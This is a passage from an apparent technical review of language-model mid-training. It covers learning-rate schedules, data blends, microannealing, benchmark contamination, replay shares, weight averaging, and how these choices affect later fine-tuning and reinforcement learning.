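The result depends heavily on the learning rate at the start of the stage. The real OLMo 2 7B entered mid-training at a little under a fifth of its peak learning rate, which cuts a 50-billion-token run's share to about 3%. Mathematics data still raised the score on the GSM8K sample to 52.0, compared with 27.0 for the old mix. Both runs started from the same checkpoint and used the same schedule, so the difference came from the data.

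### OLMo 2 at higher peak rates

If late data benefit from larger updates, a higher learning rate throughout training might make annealing more effective. Walsh and colleagues trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with peak rates of 3, 6, 9 and $12\times10^{-4}$. They also tried $30\times10^{-4}$, but abandoned it when the loss spiked during warmup. Higher rates gave a lower training loss at first, but lower rates did better later. The lowest rate took well over 200 billion tokens to do better than the second lowest, so someone running a short experiment would have picked the wrong one.

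All four models were annealed over 50 billion tokens, starting from their checkpoints at 300 billion tokens. The three with higher learning rates were also annealed over 100 billion tokens from the same checkpoints. Annealing lowered the loss more for the models with higher rates, but the extra gain only made up for their higher loss beforehand. All the runs finished at nearly the same loss, though the model with the lowest rate ended slightly higher.

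Walsh and colleagues repeated the comparison at 2 trillion tokens with the two lowest peak learning rates, annealing on 100 billion tokens of high-quality data. The OLMES scores were 73.8 for $3\times10^{-4}$ and 73.9 for $6\times10^{-4}$. The GSM8K score was 2.8 points better with the higher rate, a difference they consider interesting but unsettled.

The runs' convergence fits the noise account well, since a higher learning rate should raise the loss temporarily and annealing should remove the excess. It fits the other half of the river-valley formula less well, because doubling the learning rate should double the distance travelled downstream, and there is no sign of that in these runs. Weight decay may partly explain this, since a higher rate also makes earlier updates fade faster.

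The results also fit poorly with the running average. If annealing starts at the peak learning rate, doubling that rate raises the last 100 billion tokens' share of the average from about 30% to 51%, yet the OLMES score barely moved. The GSM8K gap is in the expected direction, because the high-quality data targeted mathematics, but it comes from one pair of runs.

### When to begin the decay

Since late data benefit from both large updates and a final reduction in noise, the best schedule may be to keep the learning rate high after the new data arrive and lower it only near the end. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* tests this. In one set of runs that differed only in learning rate, a 630-million-parameter model already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text continued training on another 21 billion tokens, the last tenth of which were mathematics.

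| Learning rate during the extra 21 billion tokens | Final loss on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Falls throughout | 1.679 |
| Constant | 1.542 |
| Starts to fall when the mathematics arrives | 1.539 |
| Falls only over the last 40% of the mathematics | 1.516 |

If the learning rate falls throughout, mixing the mathematics in earlier helps. The best such run introduced it halfway through, at 20% of the blend, and reached 1.611, which is still much worse than putting the mathematics last and delaying the decay. In all 19 comparisons, which included a 3-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and a few runs with code instead of mathematics, the decay worked best when it took up between 10% and 40% of the period after the new data arrived.

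When the researchers repeated selected runs with different or reordered examples, the loss usually varied by 0.002 or less. The advantage of delaying the decay is much larger than that, but the gap between the second and third rows of the table is too small to mean much. On the mixture-of-experts model, a constant learning rate often beat a decay that began with the new data, which reverses the order in the table.

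These results suggest that neither Loopie's constant learning rate nor Soofi S's long decline from the start of the stage is ideal. But they come from a small model learning mathematics from one dataset, and may not apply to a blend of a trillion tokens or more. The comparisons also ranked schedules only by loss on the new data. Schedules that lowered the loss on mathematics usually raised it on web text, so a developer who cares about both might choose differently.

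### Raising the rate again

A developer who adds data after a long decay may have to raise ("re-warm") the learning rate first. Glorioso, Anthony and colleagues (2024) did this in *Zamba*, an early example. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 950 billion tokens while the rate fell from $1.5\times10^{-4}$ to $7.5\times10^{-5}$. They then annealed it on 60% replay and 40% new data, including mathematics, code and instructions. For this stage, they raised the rate from zero to $1.1\times10^{-4}$, then lowered it exponentially to $10^{-7}$.

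This worked better than starting from the old final rate, contrary to their reading of the MiniCPM developers' findings. It significantly improved some benchmark scores and barely affected others, though they give no figures. They also preferred an exponential decline to a linear one. Their rate drops steeply at first and averages under a quarter of its starting value, which is nearly the opposite of holding the rate high and decaying it late. The two findings come from different models, data and measures, and it isn't clear which would hold for a new blend.

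Later work suggests that the effect of re-warming depends on how the earlier training ended. Researchers had found that raising the learning rate after a full cosine schedule makes a model worse and that recovering takes a lot of compute, and many blamed the sudden increase. Wen and colleagues saw no similar setback when they raised the rate after a short decay. They suspect that the long cosine decline itself leaves a model less suited to further training. They took models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters straight from an annealed checkpoint back to the full rate, and at three training lengths the models performed about as well as separate cosine runs tuned for each length. However, these experiments didn't involve a large change of data.

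Even after the learning rate is re-warmed, valuable data can help more in the middle of the extra training stage than at the very end. Bergsma and colleagues found this at each of three peak learning rates when they continued training a 3.9-billion-parameter model and lowered the rate linearly to zero.

When safety studies add a stage to a finished base model, the side effects of re-warming the learning rate could therefore depend on the schedule the model's developer used.

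### From loss to behaviour

These theories concern loss, and a lower loss at the end of base training doesn't guarantee a better model after fine-tuning. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that models with 1 and 8 billion parameters did better after supervised fine-tuning if their learning rate had never decayed. The proposed reason is that decay leads the weights into sharper minima, where a given change in the weights raises the loss more, while a constant rate leaves them in flatter regions, where the model can adapt more easily.

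The theories are even less informative about whether values or refusals persist. Loss is an average over every token, but whether a model refuses a request can depend on the first few words of its reply, so a model could stop refusing with almost no change in its loss.

Mid-training data are the most recent only until post-training begins, so recency gives a developer little reason to expect late alignment documents to have a lasting effect. An update's share of the weights, as given by the running average, is evidently a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. By that measure, fine-tuning for 3,000 steps at an average learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, with a weight decay of 0.1, would supply only about 0.15% of the final weights and leave the contribution of mid-training almost intact, but a run of that size can be enough to turn a text predictor into an assistant.

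## Capability gains and what they cost

Mid-training raises benchmark scores a lot for such a short stage, especially in mathematics. Walsh and colleagues tested four sizes of OLMo 2 on ten benchmarks before and after mid-training. The table shows the average across all ten and the scores on four of them: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects), WinoGrande (sentences with an ambiguous reference to resolve), DROP (questions about a passage) and GSM8K.

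| Parameters | Average of ten | MMLU | WinoGrande | DROP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 31.9 → 43.7 | 26.9 → 44.3 | 67.8 → 66.5 | 25.1 → 34.0 | 3.3 → 43.8 |
| 7 billion | 53.0 → 62.9 | 59.8 → 63.7 | 75.8 → 77.2 | 40.7 → 60.8 | 24.1 → 67.5 |
| 13 billion | 58.9 → 68.3 | 63.4 → 67.5 | 79.4 → 81.5 | 49.6 → 70.7 | 37.3 → 75.1 |
| 32 billion | 66.3 → 73.3 | 72.9 → 74.9 | 82.4 → 83.0 | 57.2 → 74.3 | 56.2 → 78.8 |

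The smallest model's 1.3-point drop on WinoGrande is the only decline among the 40 comparisons, and it may be noise. After mid-training, the 7-billion-parameter model had a higher average score than the 13-billion-parameter model had after pretraining alone. Walsh and colleagues report average gains of 10.6 and 10.3 points for these two models, but the gains calculated from their own table are 9.9 and 9.4.

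The gains are also uneven. For the 7-billion-parameter model, GSM8K and DROP account for nearly two-thirds of the rise in the average. The other eight benchmarks rose by about 4.5 points each.

Other open models show a similar jump in mathematics. Ettinger and colleagues ran the same tests on several model families at successive stages of training. The combined mathematics score of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 rose from 23.5 to 59.8 during mid-training. The score of Marin 32B, an open model from Stanford, rose from 25.8 to 49.3 while its developers lowered the learning rate.

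The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 lost some of its improvement before base training finished. Its mathematics score rose from 48.4 to 69.7 during mid-training, then fell to 61.4 in the long-context stage, a loss of almost two-fifths of the gain. About two-thirds of the data in that stage came from the mid-training blend, so the model was still training on mathematics when its score fell.

Other skills can get worse while mathematics improves. In the first stage after pretraining, the mathematics score of K2 V2, a 70-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project, rose from 46.1 to 60.1, but its score on questions that call for a written answer fell from 77.1 to 69.4. Three stages later, the latter score had recovered to 75.6.

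### The same blend on a different model

Eguchi, Hosokara and Nakayama (2025) applied the OLMo 2 blend to two models from LLM-jp, a Japanese open-model project. The models had already trained on 19.5 trillion tokens of English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The GSM8K score rose from 1.17 to 30.17 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and from 14.86 to 59.06 for the 7.7-billion-parameter one. The higher scores come from models made by averaging the weights from several runs. The best single runs reached 27.90 and 53.53. The blend therefore also works on models pretrained quite differently from the one it was built for.

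More mid-training was not always better. Eguchi and colleagues tried 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens, either holding the learning rate at its final pretraining value or lowering it linearly to zero. With the constant rate, the larger model scored 51.25 on GSM8K after 50 billion tokens but 17.74 after 300 billion. With the falling rate, it scored 46.85 and 34.04. Its other scores differed by less than 2 points between the blend sizes. The 300-billion-token blend repeats the same data, so it contains about four times as much mathematics as the 50-billion-token blend, although mathematics makes up a smaller share of it (14% instead of 20%).

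Eguchi and colleagues do not explain the drop. The smaller model did best with 300 billion tokens. They found that a constant learning rate gave the larger model a better average rank across the twelve benchmarks at every blend size, which favours the Loopie developers' position on decay. However, they held the rate at its final pretraining value, while Loopie's stayed at its peak.

### What else raises the scores

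A before-and-after comparison measures the effect of the whole stage, which includes extra training as well as the choice of data. The extra training is a minor factor for OLMo 2, since 50 billion tokens add only about 1% to what the 7-billion-parameter model had already trained on. It matters more for Marin 32B, which trained on another 1.1 trillion tokens between the two tests.

Annealing on the old pretraining mix, with no new data, gave the 7-billion-parameter model about 70% of the best blend's gain on the core OLMES tasks, but the share depends on the kind of test. It was about 60% on MMLU, where the score rose from 59.8 to 61.8 with the old mix and to 63.1 with the best new blends. On OLMES tasks that require the model to generate an answer, the old mix added only 1.3 points, compared with 7.0 for the best new blend.

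Selecting better web pages had little effect by itself. A blend built around pages that passed one quality classifier scored 73.5 on the core tasks, slightly below the old mix's 74.0. Adding a second filter for educational content raised the score to 75.2 when the filter was lenient, but left it at 73.5 when the filter was strict.

A model can also score higher because it has become familiar with a test's question format. Researchers sometimes call this training on the test task, and it can happen even when the data contains no test questions. The smallest OLMo 2 is a likely example. After 4 trillion tokens it scored 26.9 on MMLU, barely above the 25 expected from guessing on four-option questions. After another 50 billion tokens it scored 44.3. Those 50 billion tokens are unlikely to have taught it more facts than the first 4 trillion did, so the model probably learned to use what it already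 knew to choose an answer.

Instruction data seem to have a similar effect. Walsh and colleagues tried a blend with no dedicated mathematics source, in which instructions and question-answer pairs made up about 9.5% of the tokens. The model got 46.0% of their 200 sample GSM8K questions right, compared with 28.5% after a blend with the same filtered web text and no instructions. The FLAN instructions may include some word problems, but part of the gain probably comes from learning to work through a question and state an answer.

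This kind of gain can still be useful, because people want answers in a usable form. But it makes GSM8K a poor measure of how much mathematics the model learned from the blend. The OLMo 2 blend includes GSM8K's training questions, nearly 8,000 copies of such questions with the numbers changed, and billions of tokens of synthetic problems in the same style.

One check is to evaluate the model on benchmarks that played no part in choosing the data. Walsh and colleagues set aside three such benchmarks, and their 7-billion-parameter model gained an average of 4.3 points on them, compared with 7.2 points on the six the team used throughout development. They also looked at only 200 GSM8K questions while choosing data and reported final scores on the other 1,119, but holding out questions can't correct for a blend full of similar ones.

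### Leaked test items

Test questions can also get into the training data. Ettinger and colleagues focused their search for leaks on mid-training because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. Their program samples short sequences of words from each document and looks for them in an index of benchmark questions. If it finds a match, it checks the text on either side and removes the document if enough of that text also matches.

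The team removed text that matched any part of any benchmark, including the training questions, because some of their tests use those questions. An early version of the program missed the reading benchmark SQuAD and mishandled DROP, whose short questions make sense only with a passage.

Much of the leaked text was in datasets that other groups had published, such as Flan and Nemotron. Often it was a complete validation or test set inserted into a template.

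Ettinger and colleagues measured the effect by training on the final 100-billion-token blend with and without the leaked material. Removing it substantially lowered scores on DROP, SQuAD and the Minerva mathematics problems. Some of the decline may come from lost practice rather than lost chances to memorise answers, because the cleaning removed more than 60,000 DROP training questions.

Other leaks did not raise the model's scores. It scored close to zero on a set of LeetCode programming problems whether it trained on the leaked or the clean data. GSM8K had leaked completely, yet the model did better on it after training on the clean data. The developers of Marin 32B had seen the same thing and attributed it to the leaked copies being formatted differently from the test.

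The search also casts some doubt on the OLMo 2 scores. Olmo 3 took its Flan data from the subset OLMo 2 had used. Walsh and colleagues had filtered that subset for overlap with their tests, but the new program still found benchmark questions in Flan. Some of OLMo 2's 20-point gain on DROP may therefore come from DROP questions in the blend. Eguchi and colleagues point out that OLMo 2's published document count for GSM8K includes the test questions, although only the training questions went into the blend.

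### Microannealing

To find out what one source contributes, a developer has to hold the rest of the stage fixed. Walsh and colleagues introduced a cheap way of approaching this, which they call microannealing, and Ettinger and colleagues added a proper control. The standard version for Olmo 3 works as follows:

1. Take 5 billion tokens from the source under test.
2. Mix them with 5 billion tokens of web text.
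3. Train a pretrained checkpoint on the mixture while lowering the learning rate to zero.
4. Train the same checkpoint on 10 billion tokens of web text alone, with the same schedule.
5. Compare the two models' benchmark scores.

If $S$ is the score after training, the estimated effect of source $D$ is

$$\Delta_D = S(5\text{B of } D + 5\text{B web}) - S(10\text{B web})$$

The difference between the two scores excludes the effects of extra tokens and annealing, which are equal in both, but it still includes any gains from familiarity with the test or leaked questions, because those come with the source. The result also comes from a blend in which the source has a 50% share, while 20 of the 24 sources in the final Olmo 3 blend have less than 6% each.

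The original OLMo 2 experiments had no web-only run. Walsh and colleagues compared each model with the checkpoint it started from, so the measured gains include the effect of annealing itself. This probably matters little for mathematics, because annealing on the old mix had not improved the GSM8K score. Their 19 microanneals used 130 billion tokens in total, less than three full runs of 50 billion tokens each.

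In one experiment, Walsh and colleagues used TinyGSM, a set of 11 million synthetic problems that resemble GSM8K questions but have solutions written in Python. They kept the solutions that ran and contained only simple assignments, then labelled each line with the number it produced. They ran one microanneal on this labelled code and another on problems and solutions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, had rewritten in ordinary language.

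After training on the labelled code, the score on the 200 sample questions fell from 28.5 to 25.0, a difference of seven questions that could easily be chance. Training on the rewritten version raised the score to 65.5, and training on two copies of the rewritten data raised it to 70.0.

The run with rewritten text used 6.4 billion tokens, about twice as many as the run with code. But doubling the rewritten data added only 4.5 points, so length can't explain much of the 40-point gap. The mathematical content was nearly the same in both, so the form of the text must have made most of the difference. The experiment can't show whether the model learned mathematics better from prose or just learned to write the kind of answer that GSM8K requires.

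In another experiment, Walsh and colleagues mixed about 200 million tokens of mathematics with different amounts of web text, so that the mathematics made up 35% of one blend and 12% of another. The scores on the sample were 63.5 and 61.0, a difference of five questions. For this small source, the number of tokens seems to have mattered more than its share of the blend. If that holds for other material, a developer could dilute a small set of safety documents without losing much of its effect, but two short runs on school mathematics are weak evidence.

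Repeating the math data also made little difference. The score was 63.5 with one copy, 66.0 with two and 65.0 with four. Walsh and colleagues conclude that some duplication helps, but these differences are well within the noise for a 200-question test.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tested 25 sources of mathematics in 80 microanneals and kept five. Many of these runs also lacked the web-only control, usually because there were so many sources of different sizes to compare. For code, they found that an existing dataset, SwallowCode, raised the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by 10.3 points, but they made their own version because of its licence. Their version raised the score by only 5.0 points with the same number of tokens, and by 13.5 points with 12.5 billion tokens.

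### What each source costs

Both runs in a controlled microanneal use the same number of tokens, so comparing them also shows what the model loses when a source replaces web text. Ettinger and colleagues report this in detail for the Reddit flashcards and for two new sets of reasoning traces tested together.

| Benchmark | Web only | With Reddit flashcards | Web only | With reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
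| MMLU | 55.6 | 58.8 | 55.2 | 53.7 |
| Questions with written answers | 53.4 | 52.5 | 53.7 | 52.9 |
| GSM8K | 22.4 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 26.8 |
| Minerva mathematics | 6.1 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 13.6 |
| HumanEval | 16.0 | 14.5 | 7.9 | 19.5 |

The flashcards helped mainly on multiple-choice tests, which share their format. The reasoning traces helped a lot with mathematics and code but lowered the MMLU score by 1.5 points. The losses in the table are all under 2 points, and without repeated runs it's hard to tell which are real. The two web-only columns differ because the flashcard runs used 10 billion tokens and the reasoning runs used 5 billion.

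### Integration tests

A source that works well with web text may add little to a blend that already contains similar material. Ettinger and colleagues therefore also ran integration tests, in which they annealed a model on a complete candidate blend of 100 billion tokens. For each new round, they kept the strong sources from earlier rounds and added sources that had done well in microanneals. Between the first round and the fifth, the average score rose from 49.7 to 53.1, and the average after brief fine-tuning rose from 35.2 to 37.3.

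The paper reports that newer blends consistently did better on every measure, but its scores include some exceptions. For example, the score for filling gaps in code fell from 31.9 in the third round to 29.4 in the fifth, while the mathematics score rose from 48.7 to 57.1. The fifth round was the first to use decontaminated data, so the real improvement is probably larger than these scores suggest.

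The team tested two unbalanced blends to see how much the domains trade off against each other. The first had more web text, question-answer data and instructions, but no mathematics, code or reasoning traces. The second had more mathematics, code and reasoning traces and kept some web text, but had no question-answer data or instructions.

| 100-billion-token blend | Science multiple choice | Other multiple choice | Written answers | Mathematics | Code | Filling gaps in code |
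|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and instructions | 66.3 | 78.1 | 72.5 | 27.5 | 11.9 | 0.1 |
| Mathematics, code and reasoning | 62.5 | 69.6 | 65.9 | 60.8 | 35.6 | 37.7 |
| Final blend | 66.4 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 57.3 | 31.2 | 31.7 |

Dropping mathematics and code from the final blend would lower the mathematics score by about 30 points and barely raise scores on general tests, so the blend must already have enough general material for those tests. Shifting the blend toward mathematics and code would raise scores by 3.5 points in mathematics, 4.4 in code and 6.0 in filling gaps, but lower them by 3.9 points on science questions, 7.8 on other multiple-choice questions and 7.2 on written answers.

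Ettinger and colleagues chose the final blend because they considered it a healthy balance, but they do not give a formula for weighing one domain against another. In a plain average of the six scores, the final blend leads the one heavy in mathematics and code by less than a point. A developer who mainly wanted a coding assistant could reasonably have picked the math and code blend.

Instructions and reasoning traces seem to help in every area. With the total held at 100 billion tokens, a blend that included them scored higher in all six areas than one that left them out, raising the average from 48.8 to 50.7 and mathematics from 43.1 to 48.7. But this comparison used the third-round blend, before decontamination, and the instructions included Flan. Leaked test questions may account for part of the gain, and familiarity with the test format may account for more of it.

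### German and English

In *KletterMix*, Kraus, Härle and colleagues (2026) tested whether languages compete for tokens in the same way as mathematics and general knowledge. They made a German dataset by machine-translating ClimbMix, an English pretraining collection. They then annealed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 in five runs of 12 billion tokens, each starting from the checkpoint at the end of pretraining. Only the share of German varied between runs, from 0% to 20% of the blend, with English text from ClimbMix making up the rest.

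| German share of the blend | German average | English average |
|---|---|---|
| Before annealing | 44.88 | 66.03 |
| 0% | 45.37 | 66.32 |
| 5% | 47.90 | 66.45 |
| 10% | 48.51 | 66.48 |
| 15% | 48.86 | 66.57 |
| 20% | 49.89 | 66.60 |

The average score on four German benchmarks was 4.5 points higher in the run with 20% German data than in the run with none. More than half of the gain came with the first 5%, or about 600 million tokens. The average on the English versions of the same benchmarks did not fall.

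Each share has only one run, and the standard errors are about 1.4 points for the German averages and 1.1 for the English ones. Most of that uncertainty comes from one benchmark with just 100 questions. On the German version of HellaSwag, a much larger test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, the score rose from 43.9 to 49.9 with a standard error of 0.5, so that gain is clearly real. The English HellaSwag score went from 75.5 to 75.4, so any loss there was too small to detect.

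The lack of a drop in performance is less surprising given how little English data the German replaced. Even the run with the most German had only 2.4 billion fewer tokens of English, and the model had already trained on 5.9 trillion tokens. The learning rate was also low, peaking at $10^{-5}$, and annealing on English alone barely changed either average. A longer run at a higher learning rate might have shown a drop.

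Part of the German gain may also come from similarity between the training data and the tests. The training data are German versions of English web pages, and the tests are German versions of English benchmarks, so the gain might be smaller on texts and questions originally written in German.

Still, the result suggests that the capability lost by adding a new source depends on what it replaces. Olmo 3 scored about 30 points lower without mathematics data because nothing else in the blend served the same purpose. Removing a fifth of a large supply of English web text apparently did little harm.

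### How much replay to keep

Evidence on the best share of replay is mostly indirect. All three OLMo 2 blends are about half filtered web text, so they don't show the effect of a different share. In the microanneals with a fixed 200 million tokens of mathematics, raising the web share from 65% to 88% improved MMLU from 60.1 to 60.9 but also tripled the length of the run.

The clearest comparison comes from the long-context stage of Olmo 3, where the replay was ordinary-length text from the mid-training blend. In trials with 10 billion tokens, a mixture with 34% replay lowered the average score on a set of ordinary benchmarks by 2.5 points, while one with 66% lowered it by 0.8. Ettinger and colleagues chose 66% for the full run, but performance in mathematics still fell.

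More replay thus reduced forgetting in that stage, as it did in Liu and colleagues' small models trained on web text and code. Developers can't copy a replay share from either result. The right share presumably depends on how much the new data differ from the old and on the learning rate.

### Averaging several runs

Averaging the weights of several annealed models usually helps, but it requires running the stage several times. Walsh and colleagues tested it on six trial blends, training three models on each for 50 billion tokens with the data in different orders. On the core OLMES tasks, the weight-averaged model beat the best of the three for every blend, by 0.3 to 2.0 points.

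The results for mathematics were less reliable. On the 200 sample questions, the averaged model did better for four of the six blends and equally well for a fifth. For the sixth, averaging lowered the score from 60.5 to 43.0, a drop of 35 correct answers, which is far too many to be chance. Walsh and colleagues still describe averaging as consistently equal or better. Unless the figure is a misprint, averaging can badly damage one skill while the general scores improve, and a developer who checked only the general scores would miss the damage.

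Model size may also affect whether averaging helps. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, averaging the weights of two runs produced a model that scored 69.7 in mathematics, compared with 66.8 and 65.4 for the separate runs. Early experiments with the 7-billion-parameter version showed no similar gain, so the team used a single run for it.

For the larger LLM-jp model, using extra computation for repeated runs worked much better than using it for one longer run. Averaging runs of 50 billion tokens raised the model's GSM8K score from 53.53 to 59.06, while a single run of 300 billion tokens at the same constant learning rate ended at 17.74.

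## How the blend changes later training

A blend can raise a base model's scores but lead to a worse assistant, or barely change the scores but make post-training work much better. To tell these cases apart, researchers vary the stage before post-training and keep post-training the same. Most have used small models, and some add the special data much earlier than an annealing blend would.

### Five blends and four fine-tuning sets

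Liu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They pretrained models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens, starting with C4, a general web dataset, and partway through replacing some of it with one of five specialised sources. They then fine-tuned each model on Python functions, GSM8K problems, science questions (SciQ) and a small set of general instructions (LIMA). They optimised the fine-tuning settings separately for each checkpoint and averaged the results of five runs. The table shows the 1-billion-parameter model's loss on each task after fine-tuning, where lower is better.

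| Source mixed with C4 | Share | Start (billion tokens) | Python | GSM8K | SciQ | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.174 | 0.942 | 1.858 | 3.316 |
| Code | 20% | 13 | 1.888 | 0.927 | 1.873 | 3.315 |
| Mathematics | 12% | 42 | 2.175 | 0.851 | 1.876 | 3.310 |
| FLAN instructions | 5% | 84 | 2.174 | 0.942 | 1.856 | 3.316 |
| Questions and answers | 20% | 84 | 2.174 | 0.943 | 1.856 | 3.315 |
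| Better web text | 20% | 84 | 2.175 | 0.943 | 1.857 | 3.314 |

Only two of the gains are large, and both come from a blend that matches the task. The code blend lowered the model's perplexity on Python from about 8.8 to 6.6, while the other blends did not lower it.

The blends also differ in size and timing, which weakens the comparison. Given these shares and starting points, the models saw about 23 billion tokens of code and 10 billion of mathematics, but only 2 billion of FLAN. The FLAN result is therefore weak evidence about current blends, which contain far more instruction data. The question-answer and web sources supplied about 9 billion tokens each, nearly as much as mathematics, so their lack of effect is more informative.

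Liu and colleagues measured forgetting as the loss on C4 after fine-tuning. The model with the mathematics blend had a C4 loss of 3.018 after training on GSM8K, compared with 3.134 for the model without it. The code blend barely changed forgetting after Python training (3.070 against 3.075) and slightly increased it after SciQ. Across all the pairs, blends that helped more with the new task also tended to preserve more of the old skill (correlation 0.64).

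They explain this link with an upper bound on forgetting. Let $J_P$ be the loss on pretraining text and $J_T$ the loss on the fine-tuning data. If fine-tuning takes $K$ steps of plain gradient descent from weights $\theta_0$ at a small enough learning rate $\eta$, then

$$J_P(\theta_K)-J_P(\theta_0)\le-\eta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\langle\nabla J_P(\theta_k),\nabla J_T(\theta_k)\rangle+L_P\,\eta\,\big(J_T(\theta_0)-J_T^\star\big)$$

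Here $J_T^\star$ is the lowest possible fine-tuning loss, and $L_P$ bounds the curvature of the pretraining loss. The first term grows when the two gradients conflict, meaning that a step that lowers the fine-tuning loss raises the pretraining loss. The second term depends on how far the fine-tuning loss can still fall, so a blend that resembles the fine-tuning data shrinks it by lowering $J_T(\theta_0)$. Even if this lowers the upper bound on forgetting, actual forgetting may not decrease.

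### Does the blend have to lie in between?

Liu and colleagues describe a good blend as a bridge between the pretraining data and the fine-tuning data. To test this, they compared token frequencies across the datasets and calculated how much closer each blend was than C4 to the fine-tuning set. For the 70-million-parameter models, this "proximity advantage" had a correlation of 0.87 with the improvement after fine-tuning. The correlation was weaker for larger models.

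This shows that a blend's closeness to the fine-tuning data helps, but not that its position between the pretraining and fine-tuning data does. A blend made entirely of fine-tuning data would get the best possible proximity score without being between the two.

The comparison between mixed and pure data is better evidence for the bridge. Mixed runs did better than pure ones for both code and mathematics. For the 160-million-parameter model, the GSM8K loss was 1.163 with C4 alone, 1.114 with 12% mathematics and 1.159 with pure mathematics. But the pure run did not start until 105 billion tokens into training. It also needed about 23 billion tokens of mathematics from a set of 12 billion, so it must have repeated data, although the paper describes the starting points as chosen to avoid this.

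In further runs with code, Liu and colleagues varied the starting point from 12 to 105 billion tokens and the share from 10% to 80%. An 80% share gave the best result of all when it started early, but did much worse than a 10% share when it started at 105 billion tokens. Raising the share didn't make up for a late start. Results got worse from a 10% share starting at 42 billion tokens to 20% at 63 billion to 30% at 84 billion, even though the two later runs each used about 13 billion tokens of code and the first used fewer than 9 billion.

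Liu and colleagues suggest that a model becomes less able to adapt as pretraining goes on. A simpler explanation is the cosine schedule. If it ended at zero, the learning rate at 105 billion tokens was about 8% of its peak, so the model could learn little from new data. This would also explain why the results seem to contradict the constant-rate experiments, in which mathematics helped most when it came last. The results are a reason for caution about adding a heavy blend late in a cosine run, but they don't cover a blend added while the rate is still high.

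### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. If the model never solves the problem, there is nothing to reinforce, so the results depend heavily on the habits it brings from base training.

*OctoThinker* compares two open base models of about 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2, under identical reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Qwen's correct solutions grew steadily longer and its scores rose substantially. Llama typically gave a final answer immediately, then repeated itself until it hit the 4,096-token limit. Its scores barely improved, and on GSM8K they fell.

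The researchers then trained Llama on an extra 20 billion tokens and repeated the reinforcement learning. Two collections of mathematical web pages, MegaMath-Web-Pro and FineMath-4plus, produced base models with fairly similar scores. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on MegaMath-Web-Pro had improved a lot, while the one trained on FineMath-4plus had gained little and had started repeating itself again.

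Other variations changed the later results too:

- With short worked solutions as 10% of the blend, reinforcement learning worked no better than with web text alone. Adding 1% instruction data gave these solutions an advantage after about 200 steps and kept the length of responses steadier.
- Long reasoning traces at the same 10% share brought large gains, but also sudden collapses in performance and runaway response lengths. Instruction data didn't prevent the collapses. The researchers had more success with a different prompt and a length limit that rose gradually.

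For their final models, the researchers trained Llama on 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate and another 20 billion as the rate decayed. After reinforcement learning, these models matched Qwen2.5 models of the same size. Mid-training can evidently make up for what Llama lacked, but the experiment can't show that Qwen's advantage came from its own mid-training, because Alibaba hasn't disclosed the data. All these runs also added a stage to a finished model instead of changing Llama's original annealing.

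### How much reinforcement learning can add

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided the problem of undisclosed data by training 100-million-parameter models entirely on artificial arithmetic stories. They controlled difficulty by the number of operations a problem required, using 2 to 10 in pretraining and up to 20 in the tests. A solution counted as correct only if every step and the final answer were right.

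The models were scored by pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, and pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. On problems of the kind seen in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, meaning the model became more reliable at what it could already do. Pass@128 on harder problems rose by up to 42% when reinforcement learning used problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve.

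Zhang and colleagues then divided a fixed computing budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning, using 11- to 14-operation problems for both. On new problems of that difficulty, a run with 80% of the budget in mid-training had the best pass@1. On problems of 15 to 20 operations, the best split put 80% in reinforcement learning. Combining the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on these hardest problems.

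The budgets may not have been quite equal. The paper estimates the cost of reinforcement learning, in training tokens, as

$$T_{\text{RL}}\approx\tfrac{5}{3}\,N\,r\,L$$

where $N$ is the number of problems, $r=6$ the attempts at each and $L=2{,}048$ the length in tokens. The run with reinforcement learning alone had 100 steps of 1,024 problems, which comes to about 2.1 billion tokens. The run with mid-training alone had 1 billion. If those settings are right, the comparison favoured reinforcement learning, and mid-training may be worth more than it appears.

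A blend can thus make reinforcement learning effective or leave little for it to improve. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of pretraining data given to a second type of story, always in its simplest, two-operation form. Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skills to the new stories when that share was zero or 0.1%, but succeeded at 1%, even on stories with 20 operations. It isn't clear how this threshold would translate to natural language, where a "new" subject shares vocabulary and methods with many others.

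### Reasoning data from the beginning

If a model needs some reasoning data before post-training, a developer could also include it from the start. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens, with either no reasoning data or 20% reasoning data throughout. They compared a small set of long, careful solutions, a large and varied set of mixed quality, and the two combined. They then fine-tuned all the models on the small set and trained two of them further with reinforcement learning.

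| Reasoning data in pretraining | Base average | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| Small, careful set | 55.0 | 37.3 | – |
| Large, varied set | 64.1 | 46.7 | – |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 | 56.7 |

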